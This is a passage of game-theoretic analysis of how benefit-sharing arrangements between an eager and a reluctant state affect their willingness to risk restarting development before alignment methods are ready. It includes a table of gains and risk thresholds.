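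| Arrangement | Eager state's gain | Reluctant state's gain | Eager state's threshold | Reluctant state's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 | 5 | 20% | 5.9% |
| Sharing that costs the eager state nothing | 20 | 15 | 20% | 15.8% |
| Equal split of the original 25 units | 12.5 | 12.5 | 13.5% | 13.5% |

The eager state might lose nothing by sharing if both countries could use the same discoveries. Agreement would then be much easier, but both states would accept the 15% risk of resuming with unready methods. The reluctant state would gain 0.75 units from the restart, so it would no longer have a reason to expose a false readiness claim, and the reduced rivalry would make an unsafe restart more likely. Countries with no share in the benefits would face the same danger, which is an argument for giving them a vote.

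An equal split has the opposite effect because it reduces what the eager state can win by taking a risk. Both states would lose about 1.4 units on average by resuming with unready methods, so the eager state would no longer want to claim falsely that the methods were ready. Its rival could believe that claim without evidence, provided the eager state knew the truth.

The promise would have to hold after a successful restart, when the winner might be powerful enough to break it. The prize could also grow during a long pause. If the total doubled to 50 units, an equal split would give each state 25 and raise its risk threshold to 23.8%, so both would again accept a restart before alignment was ready. An absolute limit on risk, written into the agreement at the start, would not rise with the prize, but both governments would want to remove it once the prize had grown.
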